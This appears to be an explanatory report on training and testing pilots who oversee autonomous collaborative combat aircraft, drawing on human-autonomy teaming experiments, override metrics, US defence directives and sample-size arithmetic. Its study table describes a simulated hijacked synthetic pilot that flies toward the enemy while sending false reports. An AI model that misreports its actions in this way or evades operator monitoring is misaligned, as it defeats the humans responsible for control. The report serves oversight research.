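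A simple display is a good goal for routine control, but in a failure a pilot may need details it leaves out. Hunt and colleagues note that summary displays can reduce workload, but operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose faults. A display for collaborative combat aircraft could show the group in normal conditions and bring up a single aircraft when it needs help, though the screen would fill up again if four aircraft were in trouble at once.

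## Training operators for failures and surprises

A good display can show a pilot which drone is in trouble, but the pilot still has to know what to do. Instructors can teach some of the right responses, but they also have to prepare operators for failures nobody has foreseen.

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, compared three ways of training people to work with a synthetic pilot that would later fail. (Craig Johnson, who led the study, is not the Johnson of coactive design.)

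### The simulated drone task

The experiment used the same simulated drone as the 2019 trust study by McNeese and colleagues. Each team had three members, who saw different information and communicated by text. The navigator planned the route and knew the speed and altitude limits at each target. The pilot flew the drone, and the photographer set the camera and photographed ground targets.

A good photograph takes three exchanges. First, the navigator tells the pilot where the target is and what limits apply. Next, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera settings. The photographer then takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good enough to move on. If any of these messages is late, the drone spends longer at the target.

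As in the 2019 study, the synthetic pilot was really a hidden researcher. A script let the researcher produce the same failures for every team.

The 60 participants, aged 18 to 33, came from Arizona State University and the surrounding area. They worked in 30 pairs, each made up of a navigator and a photographer who teamed with the hidden pilot. Ten teams received each kind of training. Each session lasted about seven hours and began with half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. The teams then flew five 40-minute missions with 11 to 13 targets each.

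### The three kinds of training

Control training taught the participants their controls, their roles and the three exchanges. The other two kinds covered the same material with small changes.

Coordination training was meant to get people to share information before anyone asked for it. The slides encouraged this, and the synthetic pilot set an example in the practice mission. It asked teammates for missing information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60, and sent its own information sooner. The researchers hoped participants would pick up this rhythm, an effect called entrainment, and keep it after the pilot returned to its slower script.

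In an earlier experiment with the same task, an expert human who shared information early improved the whole team's communication, while a real software agent with limited communication skills made it worse. Operators may therefore learn to communicate less when they work with a platform that rarely reports anything.

Calibration training was meant to lower participants' expectations. Participants learned from slides that the pilot was still in development, was prone to mistakes, and needed persistent messaging. During practice, the pilot replied slowly, and a researcher told participants to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

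### The failures

The first mission had no failures, and each of the other four had two. Johnson and colleagues call the synthetic pilot's failures "autonomy failures" and failures of displays and message channels "automation failures". The table lists them as pilot and equipment failures because those names are easier to tell apart. To overcome any failure, the team also had to take a good photograph before time ran out.

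| Kind | What went wrong | Time allowed | What the team had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | It kept asking for information it had already received. | 7 minutes | Keep sending correct information |
| Pilot | It used the wrong airspeed and altitude. | 7 minutes | Keep sending correct information |
| Pilot | A simulated hijacker flew the drone towards the enemy and sent false reports. | 10 minutes | Alert an outside intelligence contact |
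| Equipment | The photographer lost flight data. | 7 minutes | Get the data from a teammate |
| Equipment | The pilot lost flight data. | 7 minutes | Send the pilot the data |
| Equipment | The photographer could not send messages to the pilot. | 7 minutes | Send them through a teammate |
| Equipment | All six screens went off in turn and came back on. | 5.5 minutes | Agree the target's settings early |

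The analysis excluded an eighth failure, which combined both kinds. Every team met the failures in the same order, and the equipment failures were more complex in later missions, so the experiment cannot show whether teams got better at handling failures with practice.

### What the training changed

The researchers measured communication with an anticipation ratio:

anticipation ratio = messages that offer information ÷ messages that request it

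A ratio above 1 means that people offered information more often than they asked for it. The researchers also scored each target for efficiency:

target score = 1,000 − seconds spent near the target − 200 if the team missed the photograph

A team that took 150 seconds to get a good photograph would score 850, and one that gave up after 150 seconds would score 650. The researchers also counted the failures each team overcame and asked about trust after the first and last missions.

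The table compares the two new kinds of training with control training. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot failures overcome | More (p = 0.024) | No significant improvement |
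| Equipment failures overcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Target score | Higher (p = 0.007) | No significant difference (p = 0.173) |
| Anticipation ratio | Higher (p = 0.030) | No significant difference (p = 0.517) |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference (p = 0.164) | Higher (p = 0.002) |

Significance does not show how large an effect is. For that, the paper gives partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation that the training explains once other factors in the analysis are set aside. It can be calculated from the reported F statistic and its two degrees of freedom:

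partial eta squared = (F × first degrees of freedom) ÷ (F × first degrees of freedom + second degrees of freedom)

For the target score, the paper reports an effect size of 0.07, usually considered medium. But the reported test result, F(2, 934) = 3.20, gives about 0.007 (6.4 ÷ 940.4), so the published figure is probably a misprint and the effect was very small. The analysis also seems to have treated targets as independent evidence, because the test has 934 degrees of freedom but the researchers assigned only 30 teams to the three kinds of training. This probably makes the improvement in speed look more certain than it is.

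The effect on communication was much larger. The paper gives no effect size for it, but the same formula yields about 0.24. The paper reports 0.35 for the change in trust between the first and last missions. It gives no odds ratio for the pilot failures, so the size of the most important benefit is harder to judge.

### Why coordination training worked better

These results differed from what Johnson and colleagues had predicted. They expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with pilot failures. They had based both kinds of training on a comparison of the three best and three worst teams in an earlier experiment, which is a small sample for a prediction.

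Their explanation is that the two kinds of failure required different skills. When the pilot misunderstood a message, the team had to send the right information promptly and keep sending it, as coordination training had taught them. When a display or message channel failed, the team had to find a new route for the information. Coordination training had drilled the usual exchanges, so the team had not practiced alternatives.

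Calibration training may have failed because trust made little difference to what participants could do. Only the pilot could steer the drone, so a navigator who distrusted the pilot could only keep sending messages or give up. But an F-22 pilot can override a CCA, so better calibration might improve that pilot's decisions. Also, the only malfunction participants practiced with was a slow reply, so they had no experience of a pilot that used the wrong altitude or gave false reports of its course. Even understanding a machine may not be enough, as van den Bosch and colleagues found in their 2025 search-and-rescue experiment.

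Recognising a pilot failure may also have been difficult. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) found that 22 teams doing the same task adapted better to equipment failures than to pilot failures. The paper suggested that equipment failures were more obvious, that people took longer to recognise odd behaviour by the pilot, and that they may have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little.

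The trust result is also less encouraging than it sounds. Teams given calibration training kept a steady level of trust in the pilot, even though the pilot had failed repeatedly and had just flown towards the enemy while denying it. Steady trust is well calibrated only if it started at the right level, and the study did not compare trust with the pilot's actual reliability. If the training had worked by lowering expectations, these teams should have trusted the pilot less than the other teams did after the first mission, but the paper reports a significant difference only after the last. There was no significant effect on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill.

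The finding that coordination training helped should be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the researchers had predicted a different benefit and each group had only ten teams. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect some effects. Training and testing also took place on one day, so the study doesn't show whether the new habits would last a month. The participants did not have their own aircraft to fly, and the scripted pilot, unlike some software, did not learn.

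### Disrupting team routines

Perturbation training addresses the weakness that coordination training left. Instructors repeatedly block a team's usual way of working while its members are still learning the task, so they have to find other ways to coordinate. For example, an instructor might cut the channel between the photographer and the pilot in one mission and withhold the navigator's route in the next.

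The best experiment on training operators for surprises is *Training adaptive teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010), in which 26 teams flew nine missions with a simulated drone. Some teams had disruption training. Others had cross-training, in which people learn their teammates' jobs, or procedural training, which teaches a fixed way of doing the task. Three of the missions tested how well the teams adapted to new situations.

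Teams with disruption training did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. In one test, cross-trained teams had the highest average score, and their members learned more about one another's work. Teams with procedural training adapted least. *Training adaptive teams* attributes the benefit of disruption training to the teams' experience of coordinating in varied ways, which they could draw on when a new situation required it.

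An earlier conference paper, Gorman, Cooke and colleagues' *Knowledge training versus process training* (2007), appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that teams given disruption training performed significantly better under high workload, while those given rigid training performed significantly worse in one of the missions that tested what teams had retained. The second result should concern armed forces, because they rely heavily on fixed procedures. A checklist is valuable for a known failure, such as the Predator B's frozen console, but crews who have practised only checklists may be less able to adapt when none applies.

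These teams consisted entirely of people, who can improvise. If a navigator cannot reach the pilot, the photographer can pass the message on. A CCA that accepts orders through only one link has no alternative route, however well its operator has learned to look for one. Engineers would need to build in backup routes, such as a second aircraft that can relay orders, before disruption training could teach pilots to use them.

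### Letting trainees experience failures

Disruption training changes how a team works together, but trainees also need to see a trusted machine give a wrong answer. An instructor can let a trainee work with a reliable aid until checking it starts to seem unnecessary, then make it fail without warning, so that the trainee experiences the first-failure effect in a safe setting. Afterwards, the instructor and trainee can look for the check that would have caught the mistake.

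The pooled pilot data give this method some indirect support, because pilots noticed more events outside the window after the first such event. But they did not get better at noticing events inside the cockpit, so for drone operators the discussion afterwards may matter at least as much as the surprise.

Too many failures in training can make operators too suspicious of the system. If instructors make faults ten times as common as they are in flight to give trainees enough practice, most of the system's surprising actions in the simulator may be faults, as under jamming in the earlier example. A pilot who still expects surprising actions to be faults in normal flight will override many sound manoeuvres.

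Instructors can reduce this risk by telling trainees how often the software really fails and by including surprises in which the platform is right. For example, a CCA might turn away from a radar that the trainee has not noticed. The trainee then has to judge whether the turn is a fault, as Major Search wants pilots to do, instead of learning to override whatever looks odd.

### Preparing pilots for surprise

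An announced drill leaves out much of what makes a real failure difficult. In the earlier example of a CCA approaching a border, the pilot spent 18 of the 29 seconds noticing and understanding the problem. A trainee who knows that the next exercise is about jamming practises little more than what the pilot did in the remaining 11 seconds. Instructors can make trainees practise noticing and understanding problems by varying the fault, the timing and the surroundings, and by including flights in which nothing goes wrong.

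Pilots who have coped with real emergencies can help instructors decide what to teach. General Aviation News (2025) describes a study in which Louella Bagley and colleagues at Griffith University in Australia interviewed 18 experienced pilots from commercial, military, aerobatic and aeromedical flying. The pilots had relied heavily on training and standard procedures, but the study found that personal qualities also mattered, including emotional stability, mental toughness, an ability to improvise and knowledge of the aircraft's systems.

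All 18 had handled their emergency successfully, so the study cannot show that these qualities were the reason they succeeded. Some pilots who crashed may have had them too. Knowledge of the systems is probably the easiest of the four to teach, and disruption training gives practice in improvising.

A newer study, *Unraveling the Unexpected* (2026), aimed to identify the events pilots find most unexpected, the strategies they use to manage them, and ways to improve training. A list of such events would help instructors avoid choosing failures merely because they are easy to simulate. Instructors for AI-enabled platforms would have to add to it, because most pilots have never had to work out why software made another aircraft turn unusually.

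### Training like a dog handler

The methods so far teach general skills. The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks operators also need long experience with the particular system they will use. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), he proposes treating operators as "handlers" instead of users, like the soldiers who work with combat dogs. A dog is trainable and usually reliable, but its handler can't see its reasoning and knows it may do something unexpected. The handler learns from experience when the dog is likely to misbehave.

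Under this proposal, operators would start working with the software long before it reached their unit. They would see the data that engineers trained it on, the mistakes it made and how the engineers corrected them. They would also try to trick or break it to find its limits. After a mission, they would help technicians diagnose faults and would have a say in any retraining. In combat, operators would be responsible for what the system did and could refuse to use it if the danger to civilians was too great.

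Wood argues that this familiarity is more useful than technical explanations, since owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would. But he concedes in a footnote that familiarity does not directly lead to accurate predictions, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. Knowing a system well may make operators more confident without improving their predictions.

In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024), Ryseff, an analyst at the research institution RAND, writes that explanations from AI have repeatedly made people more likely to defer to it without making the team more accurate. He thinks people should instead learn a system's strengths and weaknesses by working with it repeatedly in realistic conditions. He wants the armed forces to put prototypes into exercises now rather than wait for the technology to mature, with precautions such as a minimum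 distance between soldiers on foot and robotic vehicles.

Both proposals depend on operators finding out when the system was wrong. A pilot who accepts 200 ship identifications and never finds out which were mistaken gains confidence but learns little about how reliable the system is. Instructors should therefore be able to replay an exercise with the correct answers shown. Neither Wood nor Ryseff tested his proposal in an experiment.

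Wood also describes several limits to the comparison with dogs. A dog may make a mistake out of fear, while software may make one because of a programming error, bad training data or enemy interference. A mistake by one copy of the software can also spread across a network or point to a fault in every copy. Using identical copies helps with training, because experience with one CCA should carry over to another with the same airframe and software. But a pilot with four aircraft may also see all four make the same mistake.

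Handlers can also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a 2009 report about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Such loyalty defeats the purpose of sending a machine into danger. Wood suggests letting people train with one AI program that can operate different vehicles, so that they keep the same partner if they lose a vehicle.

### When an update changes the software

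The most serious objection to the handler proposal is that a software update can change an aircraft's behavior between one flight and the next, more abruptly than a dog's behavior would change. The operator's experience may then be misleading, as it was for the pilot of the crashed Predator B, who had mostly flown an earlier model with a different console. This can happen even when the update is an improvement.

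Suppose a CCA makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 ship identifications, 50 of them in haze (all figures invented). Its pilot has learned to check images taken in haze and catches 40 of those 50, so 20 of the 60 mistakes get through. An update then cuts the total to 40 mistakes, 5 in haze and 35 involving small boats in clear air. The pilot keeps checking the haze images and catches 4 of the 5. Now 36 mistakes get through, 80 per cent more than before the update, even though the software makes a third fewer.

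Wood would give handlers a say in retraining. This partly answers the objection, because operators who have helped to change a system know what is different. But the Air Force hopes to have roughly 1,000 CCAs, and only a few of their operators could be present when engineers retrain the software. It is also hard to justify holding a pilot responsible for behaviour that first appeared in an update made the night before.

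Retraining operators on the differences between versions is more practical. Engineers could run the old and new versions through the same recorded missions and identify cases where they act differently. Pilots could then study those cases before flying with the new version. This would take much less time than a new course, although it would miss any change that the recorded missions did not reveal. Units could also postpone non-urgent updates until after a deployment.

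### Training in military units

Public accounts of early training with AI-enabled platforms, such as the Navy's simulator exercise for F-35 pilots, contain little about how units prepare operators for failures. Search's team did plan a heading in case a CCA's software turned it the wrong way, but as a precaution for a test flight rather than as training for other pilots.

The Navy's drone-boat exercises come closer to what Ryseff recommends, because crews worked with immature software on real boats. The sailors experienced failures, but nobody had planned those failures as training. Instructors could turn an episode such as the idling of the boats in May 2025 into a simulator exercise, so that later crews can practise before it happens to them.

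The Gettysburg accident is also a reason to practise as a whole unit, because the cruiser had spent little time operating with its strike group. Training one operator to recognise a faulty identification system does little good if nobody tells the next watch about the fault.

### A training sequence for a new platform

The following hypothetical course prepares F-22 pilots to direct one CCA. It is taught entirely in simulators and uses only methods with some experimental support.

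| Stage | What the pilot does | Evidence for the method | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits | Learns where the software fails and sees an example | Calibration training kept trust steadier but did not improve performance. | Whether it improves decisions to override a real platform |
| 2. The other roles | Spends a session planning missions and another monitoring the CCA's systems | Cross-trained teams had the highest average in one of three tests of novel situations. | Whether learning a machine's role helps as much as learning a person's |
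| 3. Early exchange | Works with a CCA that asks for missing information after 20 seconds | Coordination training helped teams overcome more failures of a scripted pilot. | Whether the habit lasts, and whether a pilot can keep it up while flying a fighter |
| 4. Disruption | Flies missions in which the instructor blocks the usual way of working | Disruption-trained teams did better in two of three tests of novel situations. | Whether it helps when one team member is software |

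The first stage can be short, because the evidence for it is weakest. The instructor might explain that the classifier was trained on desert images and show it mistaking a fishing boat for a patrol vessel in haze. In the second stage, the pilot prepares a lost-link route for another trainee, then watches the CCA follow it. A pilot who has done this is more likely to know where an aircraft will go when its link breaks.

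During the third stage, the CCA prompts the pilot early. If the pilot has not sent the limits of a search area after 20 seconds, the CCA requests them. It also reports changes in its own condition unprompted. The instructor then returns the CCA to its normal settings and checks whether the pilot continues to send information early.

The instructor should introduce disruptions as soon as the pilot can complete a simple mission, since the 2010 experiment introduced them while teams were still learning. In the first disrupted mission, the CCA might stop reporting its position, so the pilot has to find it by radar. In the next, the link might fail, forcing the pilot to send orders through a second aircraft. The instructor should vary the timing and include missions without a fault, so that trainees cannot just wait for one.

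No experiment in the table tested the four stages together, and they may interfere with one another. For example, a pilot who has just learned a steady rhythm of messages may find the disruptions harder at first. Johnson and colleagues called for research that combines calibration and coordination training with cross-training and disruption. Until that research exists, the fourth stage should probably get the most time, because it has the best evidence of helping teams in unfamiliar situations.

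## Testing the team before it is fielded

Training can improve how pilots respond to failures, but commanders also need to know whether the response is good enough for combat. Tests of the platform alone cannot tell them. A run-time monitor may detect jamming almost every time and still not save the aircraft, because the pilot may respond too late. The team's success depends on both:

team success rate = share of failures with an alert × share of these the pilot handles in time + share of failures without an alert × share of these the pilot handles unaided

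Suppose a CCA's monitor raises an alert in 95 per cent of failures, and the pilot handles 60 per cent of alerted failures in time and 20 per cent of failures that raise no alert. (The figures in this and later examples in this section are invented.) The team then succeeds in 58 per cent of failures. Raising the alert rate to 99 per cent would increase this to just under 60 per cent. A clearer display that let the pilot handle 80 per cent of alerted failures would increase it to 77 per cent, but testing the monitor alone would not reveal this improvement.

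CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. The National Academies committee gave the example of a deep-learning system for detecting eye disease in diabetics, which was as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests but unusable in clinics in Thailand.

### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 first edition already listed failures of human-machine interaction and degraded communications among the causes of unintended attacks. Under the 2023 edition, weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface,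 see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. The armed forces must also provide adequate training.

To address unexpected conditions, the DOD directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. A weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operator intended must break it off or get further instructions. Operators' duties include using the weapon with appropriate care and following its safety rules, as Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

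As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, so anyone planning a test should check which version is in force.

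The Department of Defense's manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers trials that show whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. It requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm, and whether the instructions they receive are adequate. A separate Department of Defense guidebook (2025) covers developmental testing, which helps engineers find faults while they can still change the design.

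The manual sets no pass mark for any of this. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. That is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is commonly used to train air combat software.

The British equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024 to put its ethical principles for AI into practice. One principle is that the relevant people must appropriately understand an AI-enabled system and its outputs, which affects operators and their training. Another is that the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, including in unexpected conditions. British testers therefore also have to decide how to measure how well an operator understands the system when something goes wrong.

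### Running a test

Suppose testers want to know whether F-22 pilots can direct a CCA in off-nominal conditions. They use a simulator because several of those conditions would endanger a real aircraft.

The testers' first task is to choose the off-nominal events, drawing on hazard analyses, past accidents and operators' reports. The National Academies committee wanted a repository for every AI system in which users could record unusual behaviour, which would be a good source of events. Six kinds of off-nominal condition, three levels of workload and two kinds of weather already make 36 combinations. Combinatorial testing, one of the techniques in the manual, can reduce these to 18 if every pair of settings must occur at least once, although the testers may then miss a failure that depends on all three settings.

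As in training, the events should include sound actions by the AI that look odd. Otherwise, a pilot who overrides everything will get a perfect score. The manual requires testers to withhold an independent set of test data from the developers, and it would be sensible to withhold the list of events from them too.

The testers then brief each pilot for an ordinary patrol. The CCA works reliably until the pilot has settled into a routine, and then the event begins without warning. Its timing varies, and some flights have no event. Pilots in the same squadron talk to one another, so the testers should give them different events or test them close together. After the flight, the testers explain what they did and show the pilot what happened.

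| Measure | How to calculate it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Crews that notice the event in time ÷ all crews | A pilot may notice but not react visibly, so testers also need eye tracking or an interview. |
| Recovery time | Time from the start of the failure until performance is acceptable again | Leaving out crews that never recover makes the average look too good. |
| Correct overrides | Faulty actions overridden ÷ all faulty actions | A pilot who overrides everything scores 100 per cent. |
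| Wrong overrides | Sound actions overridden ÷ all sound actions | The rate looks too low if none of the sound actions is surprising. |
| Trust | Ratings of each function before and after the event | A question during the event may alert the pilot. |

Testers have to consider the two override rates together, like the acceptance and rejection rates for a platform's proposals, and weight them by the harm each kind of mistake would do.

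*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to measure trust without interrupting the work, using a rating that participants could update at any time. Twenty-eight people, five of them with experience as drone pilots or sensor operators, directed four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. The system suggested flight paths. Every three minutes, without warning, it switched between good suggestions and poor ones that might lead outside the search area or through smoke. Participants could inspect a suggested path before deciding, reject the whole list unseen, or accept unseen and let the system pick one at random.

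Participants showed more high-trust behaviour when they reported high trust, so the ratings seem to reflect what people do. Testers could use them to see when trust fell as well as whether it did. To find out whether the trust was justified, testers must also compare the ratings during good and poor advice. Advice that changes every three minutes is also very different from a platform that fails after months of working.

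### How fast a team reorganises

Recovery time shows when a team got back to work but not how it did so. When a failure blocks the usual routine, people have to change whom they talk to and what they do. Researchers can measure this by recording messages, control inputs and the vehicle's movements before, during and after the failure. For messages, a simplified version could use entropy, which measures how varied a pattern is:

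entropy = −sum over all message routes of (share of messages × log₂ of that share)

Suppose half of a drone team's messages normally go from the navigator to the pilot and half from the pilot to the photographer. The entropy of this distribution is 1 bit. When one channel fails, the team tries other routes and for a while spreads its messages evenly over four of them, so the entropy rises to 2 bits. If this peak comes 40 seconds after the failure, the team's reorganisation time is 40 seconds. A slower team might peak after 150 seconds.

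Software can calculate this during the flight without anyone judging the team. But a peak shows only that the pattern changed, and a confused crew may also try every route at once.

An analysis of two experiments with the simulated drone task, the second apparently the training study by Johnson and colleagues, tested more elaborate measures of this kind. Teams reorganised more during failures than in routine work. In both experiments, the time teams took to reach their most extreme reorganisation correlated with how efficiently they photographed targets. It correlated less consistently with overall mission scores and with the number of failures overcome. Commanders care most about overcoming failures, so this timing measure is useful for diagnosis but should not decide whether a team passes.

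Testers should also avoid scoring communication by the anticipation ratio alone. Another study of the same task found that requests for information were particularly important to success during failures. Requests lower the ratio, so testers could mark a crew down for asking for information it needed.

### How many crews a test needs

Each crew can be surprised by its first failure only once, so a test of first failures needs a fresh crew for every trial. (A crew can be a single pilot.) Suppose the armed forces want to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 10 per cent of crews would miss a certain event. If the true miss rate were 10 per cent, the chance that a group of crews would all notice it is:

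chance of no misses = (1 − miss rate) ^ number of crews

If crews miss 10 per cent of the time, the chance that 28 crews all pass is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2 per cent, and for 29 crews it is 4.7 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 10 per cent therefore takes 29 fresh crews without a single miss. A limit of 5 per cent would take 59 crews, and a limit of 1 per cent would take 299.

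Simulator studies are usually much smaller. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues note in *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen* that even a well-designed study may involve only 8 to 10 pilots. That is often enough to evaluate routine performance but not responses to off-nominal events. If all ten pilots notice the event, the result is still compatible with a miss rate of nearly 26 per cent.

Good teams will also often fail a test that allows no misses. If only 5 per cent of crews would miss the event, half the 10 per cent limit, a group of 29 has a 23 per cent chance of passing. Testers can allow some misses if they use more crews.

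| Fresh crews | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if 5% of crews would miss the event | Chance of passing if 2% would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they planned for 29 crews, saw one miss and then added 17 more crews, they would give a poor team two chances to pass.

Testing several events requires more crews. If thirty crews were split across five events, six to each, and nobody missed anything, the testers could claim an average miss rate below 10 per cent across the five events. But the miss rate for any one event could still be as high as 39 per cent, because only six crews faced it. Each event that could kill people should therefore have its own full group of crews.

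Giving three crews ten failures each would not solve the problem, because after the first failure they would expect more. Their later flights are still useful for measuring overrides, which depend on whether pilots can tell a fault from a sound action. The fresh crews could come from the training course, since a first failure in a simulator is also good training. These crews would resemble new operators more than veterans, and the claim would apply only to crews like them.

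### What simulations and models can add

Simulation lets testers cover conditions that are too rare or dangerous to test in flight. The manual requires test plans to include simulation for these conditions, and has testers combine live systems with virtual and constructive simulation. In virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, while in constructive simulation the people are simulated too. Testers must also show that the simulation faithfully represents the system and its surroundings. A simulator that reproduces the CCA's flight perfectly but sends every message without delay would make pilots seem to respond faster than they really do.

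Models of human performance replace the pilot too. They can simulate thousands of flights overnight, including combinations for which no crews are available. But every run relies on the same assumptions about people, so 1,000 runs are not equivalent to testing 1,000 fresh crews. If the model underestimates the effect of surprise, more runs will make the results more precise without correcting that error.

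Validation means comparing a model's predictions with what real pilots do. The best method is to predict average performance in several conditions and correlate the predictions with the results. The sample size is then the number of conditions, not the number of pilots, so the N-SEEV model's test on six conditions was weak even though it used data from many pilots.

Few models had passed such a test when Wickens and colleagues reviewed 160 articles in about 2012. Of the 281 modelling efforts they counted, 42 per cent had any form of validation. The share was 67 per cent for manual control but only 25 per cent for pilots' interaction with automation, and none of the seven models of communication had been validated. Of the 17 models of pilot error, nine had data for at least a partial comparison, but none had a true quantitative validation.

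Some of the comparisons were weaker than they sounded. One method for predicting errors scored about 75 per cent, but that was the share of experts' predicted errors that the method also predicted. Nobody had observed whether pilots made those errors. Another model estimated the risk of runway collisions, which are so rare that checking the estimate directly is nearly impossible. Wickens and colleagues suggested modelling the things that lead to errors instead, such as lapses of attention and high workload, because researchers can observe these more often.

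For a team with a CCA, a model is probably most useful for choosing which trials to run. It might rank the 36 combinations by how often simulated pilots miss the event, and the testers could then use their fresh crews on the few with the most misses. They should also test one combination with few simulated misses, to check whether the model leaves something out.

### When an update calls for a new test

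Test results apply to the software version the crews used. Under the manual, programme managers must set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs retesting. Testers must also support ways to detect changes in incoming data and to restore an earlier version if the system performs badly. The National Academies committee wanted routine feedback from users after software updates and a process for tracking unintended effects on human activity.

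Repeating the whole test after every update would be impractical, because a platform with monthly updates would need 348 fresh crews a year to test a single event. Engineers can rerun automated software tests after every update, but the team needs a new test only when the update changes something the operator depends on.

| Update | What could change for the operator | Suitable test of the team |
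|---|---|---|
| Corrected weight and balance figures, as after the YFQ-42A crash | Probably nothing, if the aircraft handles as before | None, after engineers have tested the aircraft |
| New classifier with fewer but different errors | Which identifications to check | Override rates, with experienced crews |
| New lost-link routine | Where the aircraft goes without orders | Whether crews can predict its route |
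| New alert threshold or display | Whether the pilot notices a failure | First failures, with fresh crews |

The second row is the easiest to overlook because an update that improves average accuracy seems to reduce the need for testing. Small updates can also add up to a large change, so it would be sensible to repeat the main team test after a fixed period, even if no single update required it.

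A Pentagon memorandum of September 2026 on defences against drones is more permissive. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The rule prevents duplicate work, but its effect depends on what counts as material. If the term covers only hardware and weapons effects, a change in when the system prompts a human for help could go unreviewed.

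### Fast fielding and fuller testing

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, he argued that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Project Agincourt, the effort to set up that command, links companies directly with military units, and its leaders have promised not to declare systems ready on the basis of paperwork. The Pentagon will decide which systems to buy in quantity based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

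This approach is useful for testing teams because operators see the system early and an enemy may try deceptions that no tester thought of. But combat is a poor way to measure rare failures. A unit may fly hundreds of missions before it encounters a particular fault, and a crew that misses a fault without suffering harm may never report it.

Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether a 90-day rewrite of the directive allowed enough analysis of the risks to US troops. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. A review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives some support to these concerns. The office surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Six said their teams had identified risks in using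 the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the answers may change.

Supporters of rapid deployment accept the need for testing. The White House memorandum that calls for removing barriers to rapid deployment also requires rigorous testing, and it defines robustness to include performance outside intended operating conditions. The disagreement is mostly about how much to test before fielding and who should do it. Under Project Agincourt, one task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That would shorten the time between finding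 a problem in a test and fixing it, but testers may find it harder to report a failure that delays their own organisation's deployment.

The value of waiting depends on how long a test takes and what it might find:

net benefit of a test = chance of finding a serious flaw × losses avoided − losses caused by the delay

Suppose that in a war collaborative combat aircraft would save two crewed fighters a month, but a hidden flaw in the team would lead to the loss of 20. A six-month test programme with a 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw would prevent 6 losses on average, but the delay would cause 12, so the force should not wait for it. A two-week simulator trial with a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw would prevent 4 losses on average, and the delay would cause 1. In peacetime, delay does far less harm, so the longer programme may be worthwhile. The case for more testing would also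 be stronger if the flaw could lead to an attack on civilians or friendly forces.

A short trial of first failures is therefore worth doing even when the need is urgent, and the full set of events can wait until after fielding. The counter-drone memorandum allows interim and conditional approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, and the same approach would suit a CCA. If pilots missed false satellite positions in the simulator, a unit could still fly the aircraft on patrols far from any border while engineers improved the alert.
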